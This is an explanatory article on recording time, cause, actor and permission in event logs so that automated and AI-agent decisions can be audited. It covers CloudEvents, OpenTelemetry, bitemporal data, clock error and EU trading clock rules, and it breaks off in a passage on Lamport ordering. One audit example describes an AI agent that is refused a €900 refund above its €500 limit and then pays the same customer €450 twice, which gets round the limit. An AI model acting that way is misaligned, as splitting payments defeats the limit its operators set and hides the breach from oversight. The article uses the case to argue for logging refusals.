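# Recording time, causes, actors and permissions in event records so that automated decisions can be audited

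## What an event record holds and what an auditor needs from it

When a customer logs in, a program pays out a refund or an administrator withdraws a permission, the software usually writes a few lines about it to a file or database called a log. Each of these actions is an event, and the data stored about it is the event record. Organisations have kept such records for decades, mainly to repair faults and investigate break-ins. Auditors now need them too, because software makes decisions and carries them out with nobody watching each step. An auditor, meaning anyone who later judges what happened and whether the rules allowed it, has little other evidence.

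One event may leave several records or none. A refund may leave one record in the shop's software, another in the payment system and a third at the bank, so an auditor who counts each record as a refund would count three instead of one.

### A record and its envelope

The record below comes from an invented online shop. It is written in JSON, a text format that stores data as name-value pairs. It follows *CloudEvents*, a vendor-neutral specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source infrastructure software.

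```json
{
  "specversion": "1.0",
  "id": "20417",
  "source": "https://shop.example.com/refunds",
  "type": "com.example.refund.issued",
  "subject": "order/88213",
  "time": "2026-03-04T10:15:07Z",
  "datacontenttype": "application/json",
  "data": {
    "amount": "240.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "reason": "item arrived damaged"
  }
}
```

Everything inside `data` is the payload, the part specific to this kind of event. The rest of the record is the envelope, which has the same fields whether the record concerns a refund, a login or a failed disk. (CNCF calls what happened an "occurrence" and the data record an "event".) Software can read the envelope without decoding the payload, and CNCF recommends encrypting the payload so that only trusted parties can open it. An outside auditor may therefore be able to read the envelopes but not the payloads, which is a good reason to put whatever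 the audit needs in the envelope. But CNCF also warns against putting sensitive information there, because any system along the way may log it. This makes it hard to decide where to record a person's identity, which is sensitive but which an auditor wants to see.

Five attributes make up the core of the envelope.

| Attribute | Required? | Content | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | Yes | An identifier, such as a counter value or a random string | Unique within one producer, not worldwide |
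| `source` | Yes | The context in which the event happened | Together with `id`, unique for each distinct record |
| `type` | Yes | The kind of event | A label is present; the producer decides what it means |
| `time` | No | When the event happened | A well-formed date and time, possibly a substitute value |
| `subject` | No | The thing concerned, such as an order or a file | Not empty, if present |

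The attribute `specversion`, also compulsory, only gives the version of the specification.

The `id` alone does not identify a record, because the shop and its warehouse may each produce a record number 20417. CNCF therefore requires each pair of `source` and `id` to be unique, and producers that share a source must coordinate their numbering. A recipient may treat two records with the same pair as copies, which helps when a network fault makes a producer send a record twice. But CNCF also accepts a simple counter as an `id`. If a producer loses its counter in a crash and starts again from 1, it breaks the uniqueness rule, and a store that discards duplicates will throw away records of real refunds without reporting an error.

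The pair also identifies the record rather than the event. CNCF allows several records for one event and does not require a producer to reuse the `id` when it resends a record. The shop's record contains an order number but no refund number, and an order can have two refunds. If two such records had different ids, an auditor could not tell from them whether the shop paid once or twice.

The `time` attribute may not record when the event happened. If a producer cannot determine that time, CNCF lets it use another value, such as the current time, provided that all producers for the same source use the same method. The core envelope does not record which method they used, though an extension adds a second timestamp.

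### How an audit differs from debugging and monitoring

Engineers collect most log data for purposes other than audit. In debugging, a programmer looks for the cause of a fault, usually in a system she controls. If the log holds too little, she can log more detail and try to reproduce the fault. Live monitoring tracks the health of the whole system, such as how many requests fail and how long the rest take. Neither job needs a complete log. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting such data. Its documentation page *Sampling* says that in high-volume systems, a sample of at most 1% often represents the other 99% very accurately.

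Such a sample is nearly useless for an audit. Suppose ten refunds in a year were illegitimate and the system keeps a random 1% of all refunds. The chance that the log contains at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Operators can refine the sample, for example by keeping every request that ended in an error or took unusually long, but an illegitimate refund may well be fast and error-free. OpenTelemetry suggests avoiding sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data and the operator has no cheap storage for the remainder.

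An auditor also arrives weeks or years later, cannot rerun the day in question, and may have reasons to distrust the company that operated the system and kept the log. US government rules address these problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of security requirements, and FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces its audit section for companies that sell cloud services to the government. An organisation must explain why the kinds of event it logs are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. It must also protect the records from unauthorised change and deletion and, at FedRAMP's strictest level, store them on a physically different system from the one being audited. A programmer's debugging log rarely meets any of these conditions, and debugging does not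 require them.

For an auditor, a complete log includes every consequential event, meaning one that moved money, changed data or altered someone's permissions, or would have done so if the system had allowed it. The log should therefore include refusals. *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, from Open Security Architecture, reprints NIST's discussion of record content, which lists "success or fail indications" among the things a record may need. Suppose an AI agent may refund up to €500 at a time. It requests a €900 refund for a customer, is refused, and then pays the same customer €450 twice. A log of completed refunds shows two ordinary payments. If the log also shows the refusal, the payments look like a way round the limit, and the auditor has a reason to investigate.

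### The four questions

About each consequential event the auditor has four questions: when did it happen, because of what, by whom, and with what permission? A missing field is dangerous because people tend to fill the hole with an assumption, and the assumption can reverse the verdict. For the €240 refund it might go like this:

- When? Without the time, the auditor may condemn as unauthorised a refund that the shop paid an hour before it withdrew the permission.
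- Because of what? Without a link to earlier events, the auditor may blame a fault in the payment system for a refund that a forged complaint set off.
- By whom? If the record holds only an account name that an employee shares with her AI assistant, she takes the blame for a refund she never saw.
- With what permission? Without the limit in force on the day, the auditor applies today's limit of €200 and reports a breach, although the limit at the time stood at €500.

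An auditor can answer only the first question from the shop's record, and CNCF makes even the time optional. The `source` gives the place where the refund happened, which doesn't answer "by whom" because a person, a fixed program or an agent could have acted there. The core attributes have no fields for an earlier event or a permission. However, CNCF lets producers add their own attributes, and published extensions include fields for the actor, meaning the person or software that performed the action.

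NIST's requirements, as listed by FedRAMP, have a similar gap. A record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of those involved, but not its cause or what permitted it. Tenable's *Content of Audit Records*, which contains older guidance on the same requirement, gives the access control rules invoked as an example of content that may be necessary, and the current catalogue lets each organisation specify additional information. An organisation can therefore add both cause and permission, but it can also meet the basic requirement without either, and then its auditor will be unable to say why an action happened or what permitted it.

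### Traces, tokens and hashes

An auditor often starts from a trace to find out what led to an event. OpenTelemetry defines a trace as the set of events that a single logical operation triggers across the parts of an application, such as everything that follows when someone presses a button on a website. A trace consists of spans, each covering one unit of work. A span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier, the identifier of the trace and the identifier of its parent, which is the larger piece of work it belongs to. Only the root span, which covers the whole operation, has no parent. For the refund, the root span might cover the handling of the customer's message, with child spans for looking up the order, checking the permission and making the payment. An auditor can use the identifiers to rebuild this tree even if the work ran on machines in different countries.

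The values in a record are only as accurate as the software or person that supplied them. In the worked example in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, one child span ends four hours after its parent. This is almost certainly a typo, but the record is still well formed.

Systems commonly represent permission as an access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for granting one program limited access to another, defines the token as a string denoting a specific scope (the range of things it permits), lifetime and other conditions of access. In the standard's example, a woman wants a printing service to print pictures that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the service her password, she approves the request with a server that the photo site trusts, and this server issues the printing service a token for the pictures. The photo site checks the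 token before it serves a request, which makes it an enforcement point, the component that allows or refuses each request when it is made. In some systems, a separate service holds the rules, decides whether to allow the request and returns its answer to the enforcement point.

A token may contain the details of the authorisation or only a reference to details kept on another server. If an event record holds only the reference, an auditor can no longer use it to find out what was authorised once that server deletes the details.

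A hash is a short value that a program computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one. SHA-256, a common method, turns the three letters "abc" into a string of 64 characters beginning ba7816bf. If the method is good, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. An auditor who has the hash of a record from March can compute the record's hash again in October, and if the two differ, the record has changed since March. A log can also store hashes in place of data that should not appear in it, such as tokens. Anyone who finds a working token in a log may be able to use it, whereas the token's hash only lets them check whether two requests came with the same token.

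### Why agents raise the stakes

A conventional service follows fixed rules, so even if its log has little detail, an auditor can read the program and work out roughly what it did with a given input. An agent is software in which a model, typically a large language model, chooses the next action at run time. An auditor cannot tell from the program which steps the agent took, and a second run with the same input may take different ones. The event records therefore need to include information that an auditor of a conventional service could get from the source code.

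Some agents also create sub-agents to carry out subtasks without continuous human intervention, according to TechInformed's coverage of guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries issued in May 2026. A sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds. By the time a customer complains, it is gone, and its instructions and the text it was working from may be gone too. The guidance, Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), separates accountability risks from the risks of excessive privileges or bad configuration. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency and one of the six, connects "accountability gaps" with the autonomy of agents and their links to one another.

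An agent's records must let authorised people reconstruct and verify what it decided and did, both while it runs and after it has finished. For the refund, the auditor needs the customer's message, each tool call with its parameters and results, any sub-agent the agent started, the decision at the enforcement point, and the payment. A copy of the agent's final answer is not enough. If the payment company runs its own agent, part of the chain is in that company's log, and the two organisations must have agreed beforehand on identifiers that link the two parts.

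## When an event happened and when it was recorded

The refund record from the online shop has one timestamp, 10:15:07. Such a record usually passes through several programs on different machines before an auditor can read it, and each program can add a time from its machine's clock. An audit needs to distinguish three of these times.

- Source time is when the event happened, according to the clock of the system where it happened. For the refund, the shop's server sets it.
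- Observation time is when a collector first saw the event, according to the collector's clock. A collector is a program that picks up records from other software, for instance by reading its log files, and passes them on.
- Ingestion time is when the record entered the store that the auditor reads, according to that store's clock.

Suppose the shop pays the refund at 10:15:07, a collector reads the log file at 10:15:30 and the store accepts the record at 10:16:02. An auditor who wants to know whether the permission to pay was still in force needs the source time. If she wants to know whether a supervisor who searched the store at 10:15:45 could have found the refund, she needs the ingestion time. The observation time helps her locate a delay. It also gives her a latest possible time for an event with no source time, since a collector cannot see an event before it happens. (Real clocks also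 disagree with one another, which is a separate problem. The clocks in these examples are all correct.)

### The rules for each field

OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* has separate fields for source time and observation time. CloudEvents has a `time` field, and an optional extension adds `recordedtime`, which API Design Essentials' *[ADE-612] Event Recording Time* explains for developers. Elastic, which makes software for storing and searching logs, defines its main timestamp in *Base Fields* and two more in *Event fields*.

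| Field | Time it should hold | Whose clock | If the source time is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry `Timestamp` | When the event occurred | The origin's | Field may be absent |
| OpenTelemetry `ObservedTimestamp` | When the collection system observed the event | The collector's | No change |
| CloudEvents `time` | When the event happened | Not specified, in practice the producer's | Absent, or a substitute such as the current time |
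| CloudEvents `recordedtime` | When the producer created the record | The producer's | No change |
| Elastic `@timestamp` | When the event originated | The source's | Typically the time the pipeline first received the event |
| Elastic `event.created` | When a collector first saw the event | The collector's | No change |
| Elastic `event.ingested` | When the event reached the central store | The store's | No change |

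If a program creates its records with OpenTelemetry's own library, `Timestamp` and `ObservedTimestamp` are typically equal, so equal values don't by themselves indicate an error. For a record from any other source, `ObservedTimestamp` comes from the clock of the OpenTelemetry code that picked it up. If a recipient can hold only one timestamp, OpenTelemetry recommends using `Timestamp` if it is present and `ObservedTimestamp` otherwise.

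The store has to add its own time when a record arrives, because neither CloudEvents field is an ingestion time. In the example from API Design Essentials, an event happens at 10:30:00 and the producer creates the record at 10:30:05. If the record then waits in a queue for a day, both values stay the same, because the guide does not allow programs along the way to change `recordedtime`. Without an arrival time, the record would not show the delay.

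Elastic makes `@timestamp` compulsory for every event, so software that receives a record without a source time has to put something in the field, and the time it has at hand is the time of receipt. Defaulting to the current time is correct in a field for ingestion time. In one of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's schemas, the field for arrival in the central store defaults to the current time, while the field for when a collector first read the event has no default.

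### How an arrival time becomes a source time

Google Cloud's *OTLP log record to log entry mapping* describes how Google's log store handles OpenTelemetry records. The store sets `timestamp` to the source time if there is one, otherwise to the observation time, and failing that to the ingestion time. A separate field, `receiveTimestamp`, always holds the ingestion time.

Suppose that at 10:00 the shop withdraws an agent's permission to pay refunds. The agent paid its last refund at 09:58, but the payment program writes log lines without a time. The collector, which has just restarted after a fault, reads the line at 10:03 and uses that time as the record's `timestamp`. The store accepts the record at 10:04, which becomes its `receiveTimestamp`. The auditor sees a refund three minutes after the agent lost its permission, in a record that looks like any other that took a minute to arrive.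 If the collector had supplied no time either, both fields would read 10:04, and the identical times might at least make the auditor suspicious.

Conversion between formats can remove even that clue. OpenTelemetry's *Data Model Appendix*, which gives non-binding examples, copies Elastic's `@timestamp` into `Timestamp`. If Elastic's software filled `@timestamp` with the time of receipt, that time ends up in a field defined as a reading of the origin's clock. The appendix also copies into `Timestamp` the Windows field for when the system logged an event. Programs usually log events soon after they happen, but they can also log them much later.

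The substitution can also happen before a record leaves the program that creates it. GitHub's *Set a default time on CloudEvent* documents a change to a software library that gives each new record a time if the developer does not supply one. It gives the reason that the field is optional and "It is nice to default it", as the library's versions for other languages already did. If the default is the current time, it does little harm in a program that writes each record right after the event, but a program that turns yesterday's file into records today would date yesterday's events to today. Under CNCF's consistency rule, an auditor who learns which substitute one producer used at least knows it for the whole source.

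A source time can also be missing because nothing happened. For example, a hospital may need to record that it did not send a message to a patient. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, had no field for when someone recorded this, and HL7's *Extension* (2025) adds one. The same need arises if an agent should have warned a customer and didn't. The time when someone noted the omission is real, but any single time entered for the omission itself would be invented.

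It is better to leave an unknown source time empty, or to add a field for where the value came from. The auditor of the 09:58 refund would then know only that it happened at or before 10:03, which would not justify reporting a breach.

### Late, repeated and back-filled records

Delays between an event and its record are often normal. *Semantics of Time-Varying Information* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1996) describes a chemical plant whose temperature readings might always take more than 30 seconds to reach the database. Its other example is a company that copies its sales records to a central database once a month, when some are a few hours old and others a month old. Records can also come early, as when an employer sends the bank its salary payments several days before they take effect.

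A timeline sorted by a single timestamp goes wrong in a different way for each kind of delay. Verraes (2022), in *Eventsourcing Patterns*, gives the example of a bank statement that arrives every midnight with the day's transactions. If the timeline is sorted by ingestion time, the day's payments all appear just after midnight, on the wrong date. If it is sorted by source time, each payment appears in its proper place, but Monday's timeline changes when the statement arrives. An auditor who later tries to reproduce a report from Monday evening will get different figures and may wrongly suspect the person who wrote it.

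Records arrive out of order when some take longer than others. *Events and timestamps*, Roden's article on the German technology site heise, describes a library app that records a loan while the phone is offline and uploads it hours later. If a reader borrows a book at 14:00, returns it at the desk at 16:00 and her phone reconnects at 18:00, sorting by ingestion time puts the return before the loan.

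Records are repeated when programs resend or reprocess data. Crossref, which collects mentions of scholarly articles on sites such as Wikipedia, warns that its collecting programs may receive archives of old data, scan old date ranges again or retry failed inputs. It therefore stores both when a mention occurred and when a program submitted it. If the copies of a record keep their source time, an auditor can spot them by sorting on that time, which places them next to each other. Sorting by ingestion time may leave them months apart. Copies are hardest to recognise if the program gives each one a new identifier and, by default, the current time.

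Back-filling means adding records of old events in bulk, often when moving to a new system. Roden points out that the automatic timestamps on years of imported history would all show the day of the import. Sorting by source time avoids this false burst of activity, but it makes the imported records look as if they had been available all along, which is a more serious problem in an audit. A manager may then seem to have overlooked a series of complaints that were not in the system until last week.

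Back-filling can also be dishonest. If an employee writes a record in October about an approval he claims to have given in March, the source time alone makes it look like a record from March. Elastic notes that, assuming no tampering, its three timestamps should run in order from origin to collector to store. Checking this order catches a source time later than the arrival time, but the employee's record passes. The only sign of a problem is the seven-month gap between the source time and the ingestion time. An honest import would show the same gap, so the auditor has to ask for an explanation.

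In Google Cloud, a store's retention period determines the oldest timestamp it accepts, which limits back-filling. If the period is 30 days, a device that was offline for 40 days could not deliver its earliest records with their true times. If those records had no timestamps, the store would accept them and assign their time of arrival. An operator who wants to save old records therefore has a reason to remove the original times, which the auditor needs.

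For systems that keep their data as a sequence of events, Verraes rejects inserting a late record at the point in the log where it belongs, because other programs have already read and acted on the events that follow, and the system would have to tell all of them about the change. The insertion would also hide from an auditor that the record was late.

### Valid time and transaction time

Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s. Ben-Zvi (1982) distinguished effective time from registration time, and Copeland and Maier (1984) distinguished event time from transaction time. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) compared these and other proposals, found that each defined its terms slightly differently, and proposed clearer definitions. Valid time is when a stored fact is true in reality, and transaction time is when the database holds it. *The TSQL2 Data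 Model* (Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo) calls data models that support both "bitemporal" and counts Ben-Zvi's among them.

In an example from Snodgrass and Ahn, an associate professor named Merrie became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the university did not record the promotion until 15 December. A bitemporal database keeps three rows about her.

| Rank | True from | True until | In the database from | In the database until |
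|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 1 Sep 1977 | open | 25 Aug 1977 | 15 Dec 1982 |
| Associate | 1 Sep 1977 | 1 Dec 1982 | 15 Dec 1982 | open |
| Full | 1 Dec 1982 | open | 15 Dec 1982 | open |

On 15 December the database closes the old row and adds two new ones, and it deletes nothing. An auditor can now ask what the database held at time T about time S. The answer consists of every row for which

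true from ≤ S < true until, and in the database from ≤ T < in the database until.

If S is 5 December and T is 10 December, only the first row qualifies, and Merrie is an associate professor. If S is still 5 December but T is 20 December, only the third row qualifies, and she is a full professor. Someone who paid her the lower salary on 10 December followed the database correctly, although she was owed more.

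A database that stores only one of the two times can't settle this. If it stores only valid time, it shows Merrie's rank on 5 December as "full" and has no record of ever showing anything else, so the payroll clerk appears to have made a mistake. If it stores only transaction time, it shows her rank on 10 December as "associate" but dates the promotion to 15 December, and Merrie loses two weeks of higher pay.

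The two times also follow different rules for changes. According to Jensen and Snodgrass, a user may set valid time to any point in the past or future and may correct it later. Transaction time can't lie in the future and can't change, since nobody can alter what the database held last week. The store should therefore set transaction time itself and ignore any value the sender supplies. In EPCIS, a standard for recording the movement of goods, the store ignores the recordTime field when someone submits an event and must include it when someone retrieves one, according to GS1 Germany's *Element recordTime* (2008).

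In an event store, ingestion time corresponds to the start of transaction time. Source time is when the event happened, much as valid time is when a fact is true.

### A loan refusal and a late correction

A bank's AI agent refuses a loan at 14:02 because the applicant's file shows an income of €2,400 a month, which is too low. The true figure is €4,200, but a clerk had swapped two digits. A colleague at a branch had noticed the error and entered a correction at 13:50, but the branch's connection was slow and the correction did not reach the bank's central store until 14:05.

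| Event | Source time | Ingestion time |
|---|---|---|
| Branch corrects the income to €4,200 | 13:50 | 14:05 |
| Agent refuses the loan | 14:02 | 14:02 |

When an auditor sorts the records by ingestion time, the correction appears three minutes after the refusal, so the agent could not have used it. The bitemporal query also shows this, since the store held an income of €2,400 for the applicant at 14:02 and €4,200 from 14:05. If the auditor sorts by source time instead, the correction appears twelve minutes before the refusal, and the agent seems to have ignored it.

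The source times still matter. The applicant did earn enough, so the bank should reconsider the loan whether or not the agent was at fault. The bank's central store also had the right figure from 14:05, so the auditor can ask why nobody reopened the case that afternoon.

However, the ingestion time shows that the agent didn't ignore the correction only if the agent got its data from the central store. If it reads the branch's own database, it may have had the correction at 13:51 and ignored it. The ingestion time can also make the agent look wrongly at fault. Suppose the correction had reached the central store at 13:55, but the agent was working from a copy of the file that it had loaded at 13:45. An auditor who relied on the ingestion time would conclude that the agent had overlooked the correction, when the agent never had it.

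Jensen and Snodgrass observe that a fact acquires several transaction times when one database passes it on to another. If the receiving database keeps the earlier times, an auditor can use it to work out what the source held at a given moment. For the loan, the central store should therefore keep both its own ingestion time and the time the correction entered the database that the agent reads. This would establish only that the correction was available to the agent, because an agent that takes several minutes over a case may read the income just once, at the start.

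The record of the refusal must therefore name the data that the agent read, for example "applicant 5531, version 7". If the correction created version 8, the agent decided on the old figure, regardless of the timestamps. The bank must also keep version 7. Many databases overwrite the old value, which would leave the auditor with a version number but not the data it refers to. If the decision record included a hash of the data, she could check a copy of version 7 that someone else had kept, but she could not recover the income from the hash.

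### Should business time go in the envelope or the payload?

The correction also has another time. The applicant may have earned €4,200 since January, long before the branch entered the correction at 13:50. Developers often call this date business time, meaning when something happened or took effect outside the software, and they disagree about where to record it.

Verraes wants the time an event happened to be in the payload, under a name that describes its purpose, such as `deposited_at` for a bank deposit. The producer has to supply the time rather than let it default to "now". His reasons are mostly about keeping software easy to understand and change. Another developer can see what `deposited_at` means without guessing whether the store's general timestamp is the right one to use. The company can replace its store without changing the programs that use the date. The field can also be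 as precise as the business needs, perhaps only to the day. He accepts that the payload will sometimes repeat a time that is already in the envelope.

Roden also wants business time in the payload and adds that envelope fields may disappear when someone converts records to another format. He argues that the difference between business time and recording time matters even when the delay is small, because the two times mean different things. He describes the CloudEvents `time` field as the time of recording, but CNCF defines it as the time the event happened. Still, he is right that much software fills the field automatically when it stores an event, and an auditor has to work with what the software wrote.

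There are also good reasons to put the occurrence time in the envelope. An auditor who compares refunds, loans and logins needs one field that means the same thing in all of them, rather than `deposited_at` in one kind of event and `borrowedAt` in another. If the payload is encrypted, she may not be able to read those fields. API Design Essentials keeps both the occurrence time and the recording time in the envelope and recommends that recipients be able to process events by either. OpenTelemetry gives a field a fixed place in its format only if the field is common and has the same meaning in every known log format. Source time meets that test, unlike a library book's due date.

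For an audit, it is best to put the event's source time in the envelope, with no default value, and any other business dates in the payload. But it can be hard to decide what the event is. Verraes imagines a company that tracks car crashes and ends up recording separate times for the crash, the driver's phone call, the operator's entry of the report, and storage. If the event is the crash, no clock in the company's systems measured its source time, and the driver's recollection would look like a clock reading in the envelope. If the event is the entry of the report, the operator's computer measured the source time, and the time of the crash goes in the payload as reported by the driver.

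## Clock error and the order of events

The timeline of the loan refusal depends on two clocks, one at the branch and one at the bank's central store. If the branch's clock was 15 minutes slow, the colleague really entered the correction at 14:05, three minutes after the refusal, so nobody overlooked anything.

Clock offset is the difference between a clock's reading and true time (UTC) at a given moment. A clock that reads 12:00:00.150 when the true time is 12:00:00.120 has an offset of +30 milliseconds (ms). Computers count time with quartz crystals, which all run slightly fast or slow, so the offset changes from hour to hour. Google assumes that its machines' clocks gain or lose up to 200 microseconds per second, according to course notes from the University of Washington. At that rate, an uncorrected clock would be wrong by about 17 seconds after a day.

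Two timestamps from the same clock have nearly the same offset, so their order is usually right. But if the machine sets its clock back by 300 ms between two events that are 100 ms apart, the later event gets the earlier timestamp. Timestamps from two machines have unrelated offsets, so an auditor can't compare them unless she knows how large the offsets might be.

### Timestamps as intervals

Suppose the permission service records at 12:00:00.120 that a supervisor has withdrawn an agent's permission to pay refunds. The payment system, on another machine, records a refund by that agent at 12:00:00.180. The refund looks like a breach because it appears to come 60 ms after the withdrawal. But if the permission service's clock was 50 ms slow and the payment system's clock was 40 ms fast, the refund happened at 12:00:00.140, while the agent still had permission, and the withdrawal happened at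 12:00:00.170.

The auditor needs a bound on how far the clock can be ahead of or behind true time. Each timestamp then defines an interval that must contain the true time.

| Event | Clock reading | Bound | Earliest possible | Latest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of permission | 12:00:00.120 | ± 50 ms | 12:00:00.070 | 12:00:00.170 |
| Refund | 12:00:00.180 | ± 40 ms | 12:00:00.140 | 12:00:00.220 |

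The intervals overlap between .140 and .170, so the order is unknown. Event *a* certainly came before event *b* only if the latest possible time of *a* is earlier than the earliest possible time of *b*, so the readings must differ by more than the sum of the two bounds. Here they differ by 60 ms, and the bounds add up to 90 ms. With bounds of 20 and 15 ms, the same readings would prove that the refund came second.

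The error bounds don't show that the refund probably came second, because they give no information about which offsets within them are likely. The chance that the refund came first would be only about 6% if every offset within the bounds were equally likely and the two clocks were independent, but the bounds alone don't justify those assumptions. The error also does not average out over many events, because a clock that is 40 ms fast for one refund is probably about 40 ms fast for every refund that afternoon. Twenty apparent breaches of 60 ms each could therefore all result from the same clock error, without any real breach.

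### What the record should carry

The bound on a clock's error usually comes from the way the machine sets the clock. The machine sends a request to a time server, receives the server's time in reply and measures how long the exchange took. If the round trip took 80 ms, the machine cannot measure the outward and return journeys separately, so it assumes each took half the time. The resulting estimate can be wrong by at most 40 ms, provided the server's own time is right. The bound must then grow until the next exchange because the clock drifts.

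A record therefore needs the estimated clock offset, a bound on the error of that estimate and the synchronisation source. Preferably, it also includes the time of the last synchronisation. The refund record could store these values as follows (the field names are invented).

```json
"clock": {
  "offset_estimate_ms": 12,
  "error_bound_ms": 40,
  "sync_source": "time.example.com",
  "last_sync": "2026-03-04T10:14:52Z"
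}
```

If the raw reading is 10:15:07.200 and the estimated offset is 12 ms, the auditor subtracts the offset and gets 10:15:07.188, give or take 40 ms. The producer should keep the raw reading in the source time and let the auditor subtract the offset. If the producer corrects the time itself, it has to set the offset estimate to zero, or the auditor will correct the time again. A system that writes thousands of records a second can save space by writing a separate clock record every few seconds.

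The time source matters because the error bound is wrong if the time server is wrong. Two machines that follow the same faulty server may still agree closely enough for an auditor to order their events, but she can't compare their timestamps with the bank's. If she knows that both machines used that server, she can correct both logs once somebody discovers the fault.

### The blackout of August 2003

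According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004), the blackout began a few minutes after 16:00 Eastern Daylight Time and affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. To find the cause, investigators had to arrange records from many companies' equipment in a single sequence. Most of the data had timestamps, but companies applied them in different ways and not all of the clocks followed the national time standard, so checking when each event had really happened became a large task. The task force recommended that regulators require data recorders synchronised by GPS, whose signals carry precise time.

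In a cascade like the 2003 blackout, lines and power stations can disconnect within seconds of one another, so a clock error of a few seconds can make a consequence look like a cause. The investigation also crossed company boundaries. *Data Management Issues Associated with the August 14, 2003 Blackout Investigation* describes a team with experts from many organisations. An audit of agents that deal with other companies' agents would face the same difficulty, because no single operator controls all the clocks.

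An auditor can sometimes estimate the difference between two machines' clocks if the machines exchanged messages. Suppose each machine logs times by its own clock, and a request left the agent's machine at 10:15:07.000 and reached the payment system at 10:15:06.400. A message can't arrive before it leaves, so the agent's clock was at least 600 ms ahead. The reply left the payment system at 10:15:06.500 and reached the agent's machine at 10:15:07.300, so the agent's clock was at most 800 ms ahead. By assuming a difference of 700 ms, the auditor can line up the two logs to within 100 ms. This works only for events close in time to the exchange, and it doesn't show how far either clock was from UTC.

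### Google's TrueTime

Google's Spanner, a database spread over data centres around the world, uses bounded clock error to put its changes in the right order. Its clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval rather than a single time, and the true time lies between the interval's earliest and latest values (Princeton University course slides, 2025).

The data centres have time servers with GPS receivers or atomic clocks. Each machine checks several servers, including some in other data centres, and rejects any whose times disagree with the rest. Further slides from Princeton University show that the bound on a machine's clock error is about 1 ms just after synchronisation and then grows by the assumed 200 microseconds per second. After 30 seconds it has grown by 6 ms, and the next synchronisation brings it down again. The bound averages about 4 ms.

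Spanner uses the interval when it commits a change, which means making it permanent. Suppose TrueTime returns an interval from .100 to .108. Spanner timestamps the change with the latest value, .108, then waits until the earliest value of a new interval is past .108 before making the change visible. By then .108 is certainly in the past, so any change that starts afterwards, on any machine, gets a later timestamp. The wait typically lasts less than 10 ms.

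A log of refunds or logins can record each time as an interval that allows for clock error, but waiting for the interval to pass helps only where the system controls when an event takes effect. A permission service could delay the withdrawal of a permission by 10 ms, until its timestamp was certainly past. A customer's click has already happened when the software records it, so the system cannot delay it.

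The method also relies on clocks staying within the assumed drift rate. If a faulty clock gained 500 microseconds a second, the true time could fall outside the interval, and the timestamp would not show the error. According to Princeton's slides, Google responds to this concern with a year of data in which its machines had faulty processors six times as often as faulty clocks.

### Clock limits for trading in the European Union

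Small clock errors matter more to stock exchanges than to most organisations because one exchange may receive several thousand orders a second. EU law therefore limits how far the clocks that record trading events may diverge from UTC.

Guides written before 2026 usually cite Delegated Regulation 2017/574, which no longer applies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), numbered 2025/1155, repealed it with effect from 2 March 2026. The new regulation entered into force on 23 November 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025), but its articles on clocks have applied only since 2 March 2026. The Commission adopted an amendment in July 2026, most of which will apply from March 2027. A&O Shearman's summary, *EC adopts MiFIR RTS amendments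 on derivatives, package orders and consolidated tape* (2026), describes changes to the data that firms must supply and mentions no changes to the clock rules.

The limits now in force are as follows. Granularity is the smallest step that a timestamp can show.

| Who or what | Maximum divergence from UTC | Granularity, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Trading venues with systems that respond within 1 ms | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
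| Trading venues with slower systems | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Venue members using high-frequency algorithms | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Trading by voice, negotiated trades, and quote requests that need a human response | 1 second | 1 second |
| Firms that publish or consolidate trade data | 1 ms | 1 ms |

The limit is looser for human trading because a more accurate clock would not make those records much more accurate. People take time to agree on a trade, and more time passes before someone enters it into the system.

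The older table allowed the fastest systems a granularity of 1 microsecond, and is reproduced in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. The new rules require 0.1 microseconds but leave the permitted divergence at 100 microseconds. Finer timestamps help to order events recorded by one clock, but not events at two firms, whose clocks may legally differ by 200 microseconds, 2,000 times the new granularity. At 5,000 orders a second, the average gap between orders is also 200 microseconds, so an auditor often couldn't tell from timestamps alone which of two firms acted first.

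The older table also had a row for "any other trading activity", with a limit of 1 ms. The version that the European Commission (2025) published in the Official Journal omits this row, so the table for venue members gives no limit for a firm whose software trades electronically but not at high frequency. This could include a firm whose AI agent buys shares a few times an hour.

The rules also require venues and their members to be able to show how their clocks trace back to UTC, identify the exact point where the system applies timestamps, and show that this point stays the same. They must review the arrangement at least once a year. An auditor of any other system would want the same information. The timestamping point matters because a timestamp from the network card at the edge of a machine and one from a busy program inside it can differ by more than the clock error. Firms may take UTC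 from satellites if they remove any offset from UTC. GPS time, for instance, ignores leap seconds and has been 18 seconds ahead of UTC since 2017.

### Order without clocks

An auditor can be sure of the order of some events without any clock, since a refund request must leave the agent before it reaches the payment system. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, points out that people intuitively take "before" to mean "at an earlier time". Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave a definition that needs no time at all. A process here means a program whose own events happen one after another. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if one of these rules applies:

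1. *a* and *b* are in the same process, and *a* came first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message by another process.
3. There is an event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

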